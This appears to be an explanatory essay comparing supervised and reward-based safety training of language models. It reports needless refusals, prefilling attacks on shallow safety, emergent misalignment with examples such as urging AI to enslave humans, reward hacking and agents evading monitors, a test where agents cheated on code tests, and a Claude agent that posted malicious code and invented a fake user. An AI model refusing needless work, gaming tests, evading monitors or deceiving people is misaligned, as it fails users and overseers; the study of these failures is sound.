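Results from 2026 give little reason to think that preference training or rewards alone prevent needless refusals. The Apertus 1.5 models refused far more harmless requests after their later training stages than after SFT, though those stages also contained most of their safety training. STAR-S used supervised training on answers judged by a classifier. Adding helpfulness rules to the prompt that generated its data reduced needless refusals with almost no loss of safety. Penalising needless refusals when judging answers seems to matter more than whether the model learns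 from those judgments through demonstrations or a reward.

### Safety in the first few words

A model can also pass a refusal test without having learned much. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. They measured the KL divergence between each chat model's predictions and its base model's at every token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

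On ordinary tests, opening with a refusal is enough to prevent most harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, it did so for only 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the words. In the text a base model has learned from, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

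The weakness is clearer if one writes out the probability of a harmful answer $h$:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Making the first token $h_1$ of a harmful answer a thousand times less likely makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely, even if the probability of the remaining tokens given $h_1$ stays the same. But this gives no protection once a harmful answer has started. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Several types of attack exploit this by getting a model past the opening words where it would usually refuse.

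Llama-2-7B-Chat had this weakness even though it had been trained with RLHF as well as SFT. Qi and colleagues explain why neither method corrects it. In SFT, people who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would follow.

Training with DPO can lead to the same shortcut. DPO scores an answer by adding up the changes in log-probability over all tokens, so lowering the first token's log-probability by 10 counts as much as lowering it by 0.1 at each of 100 tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that standard DPO only weakly suppressed unsafe text deep into an answer. A version that trained in stages suppressed it 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. The depth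 of safety training therefore depends on both the method and how developers use it.

Qi and colleagues' remedy is supervised. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal $r$ follows, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

Here $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was between 1 and 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, to keep it as helpful as before. As in STAR-S, the harmful passage appears only as context.

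After this training, the model continued a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases when given its first five tokens and 4.5% when given the first 40. On the same requests, the success rates of two other types of attack that the examples did not imitate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate on general questions dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Demonstrations can teach a model to recover from a harmful start if someone writes the unnatural examples this requires.

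A model giving a harmful answer may already have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. This separation appears mainly when researchers insert the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and much less in the text the model is generating. This resembles Laubrock's finding that models can represent whether a statement is true and still answer wrongly.

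### What later training undoes

Businesses often fine-tune a chat model further for their own work. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on three harmless datasets and then measured how often the models gave harmful answers. They also tried a modified loss that protects the first five tokens.

| Later training | Llama-2, ordinary SFT | Llama-2, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, protected opening |
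|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Nothing in these datasets encourages harm, yet Llama-2 became 15 times as likely to give harmful answers after learning to summarise conversations. Gemma hardly changed, so the risk varies a good deal between models as well as datasets.

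The modified loss multiplies the usual SFT update at each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\big(\beta_t\,(\log \pi_{\text{aligned}} - \log \pi_\theta)\big),$$

where both probabilities are for the demonstrated token and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before the new training. At the start the weight is 1. Once the demonstrated token has become 2.7 times as likely as before, the weight is 0.24 with $\beta_t=2$, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.95 with $\beta_t=0.1$, which they used after that. The opening therefore soon stops changing while the rest of the answer goes on adapting. The protected models learned two of the tasks about as well as with ordinary SFT, but Llama-2 solved 37.4% of the maths problems instead of 41.7%.

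The protection also worked against deliberate attempts to remove safety by fine-tuning on harmful answers. In one test, the rate for Llama-2 was 4.6% with the modified loss and 88.9% without it. But a developer can apply the modified loss only where it controls the training, as in a fine-tuning service, and not after releasing a model's weights.

### One bad habit that spreads

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that was absent from the training examples. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment and of what others have since found.

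Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding tasks. On a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For example, it recommended that AI enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose questions likely to bring out such answers, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

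In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. Someone who secretly adds a flaw to a stranger's program is probably willing to do other harmful things, and the model seems to have generalised from insecure code to other harmful behaviour in the same way.

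Refusals are a poor measure of good behaviour. In another control, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, while the models trained on insecure code still typically refused such requests. A safety test made up only of harmful requests could have missed their misalignment.

Emergent misalignment also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't require earlier safety training. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. Because a reward gives a model much less information than thousands of written answers do, they suspect that training strengthens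 a representation of bad behaviour that the model already has. Misalignment can also arise by accident, when models learn to exploit flaws in a reward.

### Why it spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a character it knows from pretraining. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely source and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

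*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers more direct evidence from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

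Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's whole character. They measured how close the original model's representation of each test request was to its average representation of the training requests. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the test request was closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act evil did not show this pattern. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same roughly halved the rate of misalignment on average.

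The two explanations can both be true, because training may strengthen a bad character that then appears mainly in situations resembling the training data. Betley and colleagues had also found more misalignment when they asked for answers in the format of the training examples.

Whatever the mechanism, the amount of spread is fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of bad answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, then approximately

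$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With a slope $\beta$ of 0.5, for example, a rise from 50% to 84% on the training subject might go with a rise from 16% to 31% elsewhere.

For a given pair of subjects, models from different families fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so less bad behaviour spread to new subjects only because the model had learned less of it. Training only three late layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice. Models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the training subject. In models not used to fit the line, it predicted sycophancy well (a median $R^2$ of 0.94) and unsafe advice less well (0.67).

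How easily the damage can be undone is less certain. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first needed only 40 examples of safe financial advice to realign Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, but developers hoping to repair a model with a few good examples should check that those examples don't also differ from the bad ones in some superficial way.

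### Hoping for the same from good examples

Developers who train on good examples rely on the same broad generalisation. If 6,000 pieces of careless code can make a model worse in every kind of conversation, a few thousand considerate answers might improve it just as broadly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* relied on this to reduce blackmail by agents through training on advice to users, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment relied on it when training models to reason from written rules. Variety seems to strengthen the effect of bad data as well as good, since spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment in the persona-subspace experiments.

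But good behaviour may not spread as easily as bad behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only bad traits. Betley and colleagues' secure-code control couldn't reveal any improvement, because GPT-4o already gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

*Latent Personality Alignment*, by Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), is a more direct test, because its training data never mention harm. The data consist of 66 statements, many of them from a standard collection of personality-test items. The model learns to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that express traits such as malice or sycophancy. Plain SFT on so little text would probably do little, so the researchers used latent adversarial training. At each step, they look for a small change $\delta$ to the model's internal representation $f(x)$ that makes the right answer $y$ least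 likely, and then train the model to give that answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\delta}\;\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to disagree with statements expressing bad traits, its average failure rate on harmful requests from unseen datasets fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Training it to agree with those statements instead made it less resistant to most attacks than before training, so the content of the statements mattered, not just the training method.

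The result is less impressive because the trained model also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests designed to sound harmful. Le and colleagues count this in their method's favour because a rival method trained on harmful requests refused 99.6%, but both models refused almost all of these requests. Without the original model's refusal rate on the same requests, we can't tell how much of this caution is new. The experiment also started from chat models that already had safety training, so the 66 statements may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. On the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same balanced settings lowered the success rate of most attacks only slightly.

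### A fair test of SFT, DPO and RLHF

Most of these experiments start from models that had already had several kinds of training, and test single answers in a chat. To compare the methods, researchers would have to start from one base model and give every version the same safety requests and the same amount of human work. The first version would train on demonstrations alone. The other three would share a smaller set of demonstrations and one set of judgments, including some that penalise needless refusals. Researchers would use these judgments to pick answers for further SFT in the second version, to form pairs for DPO in the third, and to train a reward model for RLHF in the fourth.

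The safety training would use only ordinary chats, and the test would use a kind of agent task that none of the versions had seen. In some tasks, the harm should become apparent only after several innocent steps, so that the agent can't simply refuse at the start. An equal number should look suspicious but be harmless. To distinguish a version that acts harmfully in 2% of tasks from one that does so in 4%, the test would need about 1,100 harmful tasks per version, many more than the eight questions in the original study of emergent misalignment.

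A single score for each version would be misleading, because a method can appear safer by refusing more or training for longer. The researchers should save each version at many points during training and compare the methods at equal rates of needless refusal. They could then plot the rate of harmful behaviour in chats against the rate in agent tasks, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for different subjects. If SFT, DPO and RLHF all fell on one line, the choice between them would affect how much safety a model learns but not how well it carries over to agent tasks. If RLHF models took fewer harmful actions in agent tasks than SFT models with the same rate of harmful behaviour in chats, training with a reward would have taught them something that carries over better. The researchers could then fine-tune every version on conversation summaries and repeat the test to see which method's safety lasts.

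## What training on a reward costs, and whether supervised training avoids it

Some researchers would prefer to avoid training on rewards even if it made assistants better, because a model trained to score well may learn to game whatever gives the score. A model trained to imitate has no score to raise. Reward training also has more ordinary drawbacks, including flattery, repetitive answers and a larger computing bill, and supervised fine-tuning avoids only some of them.

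### The safety case for imitation

The loss in SFT doesn't depend on anything the model writes during training, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, including tricks the developer never considered. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

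Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the argument to agents that gain reward for completing a task and lose some if a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule adds $g$ to the agent's reward, the monitor notices with probability $q$, and the penalty is $c$. Breaking the rule then pays on average if

$$g > q\,c.$$

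If the penalty for a violation is ten times the gain, breaking the rules increases the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one in ten violations. The agent can come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its developers want. Further training may also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the detection rate $q$ and can make the agent less safe. Separate alignment training may not help if the agent learns to follow the rules only in situations that resemble that training.

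In an extreme version, the model takes control of the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to training a bear by handing it fish, which a strong bear could take from the trainer. The theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can't reach the reward mechanism, but an AI's rewards are stored in computer memory, which a capable agent might be able to change.

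Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which such arguments often conflate. Reward hacking is unintended behaviour that scores well, and the boat did it without any concept of a reward. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may write honest code only because it expects a grader to catch cheating, so good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

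The best-known recent warning comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, described RLHF as a temporary fix because it trains a model to get a high score rather than to help people. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and then invented a fake user to persuade the software's maintainers to accept it.

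That agent clearly pursued its task by unacceptable means, but we can't tell from the incident whether reward training was the cause. Anthropic's models also go through extensive supervised training, and no one has run the same test on a version trained without rewards. The safety case against reward training rests mainly on the incentives it creates, and better evidence for that case comes from experiments that measure what happens as a model's score goes up.

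### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises against one. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. At first, the smaller model's score and the gold score rose together, but with further optimisation the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

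If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formulas then give the following gains as shares of each method's maximum:

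| KL divergence, compared with that at the peak | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 times | 75% | 89% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 9 times | −300% | −30% |

Reinforcement learning looks safer here only because each column is relative to that method's own peak. In practice it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The last rows may also lie outside the range in which the formulas hold. However, the best-of-$n$ formula, which the researchers chose using data for up to 1,000 answers per request, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

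Gao and colleagues think quality falls because training moves the model towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped being useful. If the learned score were just true quality plus random noise, picking high scores would improve quality less than the scores suggest, but wouldn't lower it.

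The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, answers vary in quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer has $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one request. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

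$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If 1% of answers are relevant, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to $3.6\sigma$ and 300,000 allow $4.2\sigma$. Ten times the data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 17%, and justifies an increase in KL divergence of about 2.3. A law of this form fitted the researchers' experiments closely, with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99%, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model again took the place of people.

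Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates after DPO and similar methods eventually decline, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

SFT on selected answers doesn't fully escape either, because the selection is best-of-$n$ sampling. The KL divergence it introduces is

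$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. A student that perfectly imitates the selected answers ends up at the same point on the curve. One round with a small $n$ is fairly mild, but repeated rounds move the model further. Only SFT on demonstrations that no one selected by score avoids this kind of over-optimisation, and such demonstrations may simply be worse.

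### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update after its usual evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

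The episode is good evidence that a reward based on users' approval can teach a model to flatter. But according to OpenAI, another reward had been limiting the flattery, so the choice of reward matters at least as much as whether to use one.

Training by imitation alone would not remove sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues' models became sycophantic through supervised fine-tuning on sycophantic answers. The tendency also comes partly from pretraining. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) cites earlier work that found that a hint in the prompt influences the answer through a small group of attention heads, which move information between tokens. These heads already do this in base models, and post-training changes when they act and how strongly.

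Supervised training can reduce the effect of such hints. In the simplest form of consistency training, a model first answers a question $x$ without any hint. It then trains to give the same answer $y_0$ when the prompt contains a hint $c$, such as "I believe the answer is B":

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid c, x), \qquad y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

This reverses context distillation, because the model learns to behave as though part of its prompt were missing. Two other versions match the model's internal activations or attention with and without the hint. A fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

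Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four versions on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every version made the models less likely to follow wrong hints of the kind used in training. On Gemma, the simplest version removed at least three-quarters of the hints' effect, with little loss of accuracy on questions without hints.

However, the training did not teach the models to distinguish correct hints from incorrect ones. On questions they would otherwise get wrong, it reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of hints giving another wrong answer. The protection also depended on the hint's position. All the training hints came before the question. When a hint came at the end of the prompt, the two versions that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its effect, and the simplest version made Llama follow such hints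 slightly more than before.

The reinforcement learning version also reduced the influence of correct hints as much as that of wrong ones, so this fault isn't specific to SFT. Ignoring the hint, whether it is right or wrong, is the easiest way to satisfy all four objectives. Choosing the training answers according to whether each hint was correct mostly weakened the protection. An assistant trained this way may flatter users less but also ignore a user who correctly points out its mistake.

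### Answers that become more alike

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models on summarisation and instruction following after each stage of training. RLHF generalised better than SFT to new kinds of input, especially those least like the training data, but its outputs were less varied. The difference in variety was largest among a model's answers to the same request.

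Under the reweighting formula for RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, a half-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 148, so a reward model's slight preference for one kind of poem could nearly eliminate the others. SFT trains the model to reproduce the mix of poems in the demonstrations, including those a judge would rank second.

But SFT preserves only the variety in its data, and often not all of that. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT reduces variety too. It attributes this partly to small, curated datasets, from which a model learns the most common patterns and neglects rarer ones, and partly to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token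 predictions and on the variety of its complete outputs. A single measure of diversity can therefore miss part of the loss.

Kirk and colleagues' finding on variety supports SFT more strongly than their finding on generalisation counts against it. Varied prompts and written reasoning can improve SFT's generalisation, as in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, without the narrower range of answers that a reward tends to produce. A novelist asking for twenty plots would notice the lost variety, though it may not matter to a tutor who wants one clear explanation.

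### Passing the test instead of doing the task

Current models still cheat on measurable goals, at least when their instructions are ambiguous. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated to satisfy the test in 70 to 100% of comparable episodes, depending on the model and condition. They did not deny in their reasoning that the rules existed, but some called the tests "the source of truth", and some treated the prohibition as meant only for normal cases.

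Adding one sentence to the prompt, stating whether the specification or the test had priority, ended the cheating in all 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. This is a good use for a prompt because the models could evidently act honestly without further training. But a developer can write that sentence only after noticing the conflict, and the worst cases are likely to be ones no one foresaw.

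The experiment doesn't show that rewards caused the cheating, and two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. Still, a reward for passing tests favours any trick that passes them. Betley and colleagues note that learning such tricks can lead to misalignment far outside coding.

Careful human demonstrations avoid the incentive to cheat, but filtering demonstrations with a test brings it back. A program that passes the test by cheating enters the training set, and SFT makes the model more likely to write others like it. People also cut corners and make excuses, and a model trained on what they wrote can learn to do the same.

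Demonstrations from a reward-trained model can also pass on its way of reasoning. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that others had trained to favour gambles, and which sometimes rationalised breaking a rule to take one. Models fine-tuned on its reasoning and answers picked up the rationalising. This happened in students from three model families. It also happened when the training data contained only dilemmas in which both options were allowed, so checking those demonstrations for rule-breaking would have found nothing wrong. A developer who wants to avoid the effects of rewards therefore has to know how the teacher was trained as well as what it wrote.

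### Computing power and lost abilities

SFT takes less compute than reinforcement learning. According to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but only 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures don't include human work.

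The figures date from 2022, and reinforcement learning runs have since become much longer, as with Ettinger and colleagues' extended Olmo 3 run. SFT also takes more compute when its training answers have to be selected, since training on the best of 16 answers means generating and scoring all 16. When a developer uses answers from a reward-trained teacher, someone else has already done the reward training.

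Reward training can also damage existing abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced these declines by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and their labelers liked the results just as much. SFT has no general advantage here, since it caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

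### Abilities that no one can demonstrate

The main objection to relying on imitation is that it limits a model to roughly the abilities of whoever it imitates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only by working faster and more consistently, so imitation is unlikely to remain competitive in the long term, though imitators might serve as assistants in alignment research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) acknowledges that imitating safe people has safety benefits, but argues that there is no reason to expect such a model to become more capable than the people it learned from.

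Reward training has no such limit when a program can check the answer. Türkoğlu recounts that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any SFT, so no one had to show the model how to solve the problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. As long as rewards produce gains like this, a company that gives them up will probably fall behind its competitors. Many of the most capable models will therefore go through reward training whatever its risks, and developers will need ways to align them.

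Developers can reduce some of these problems. They can use the amount of preference data to set a limit on how much training changes the model, as Aouad and colleagues recommend, and they can test for sycophancy before release. They can also teach the model good habits through supervised training on documents before training it on a reward. These habits last best if the reward also encourages them.

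Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

Using two reward models in turn should increase the gain by 69% at the distance where a single one would give its best result. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage, which the researchers did not test.

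The formula also assumes that the model isn't deliberately manipulating its grader. Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to do this, and the researchers warn that their laws may not hold for models that can. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said at the lectures that AI systems can already notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. He expects that removing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel's (2026) summary of his view in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has a better than 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
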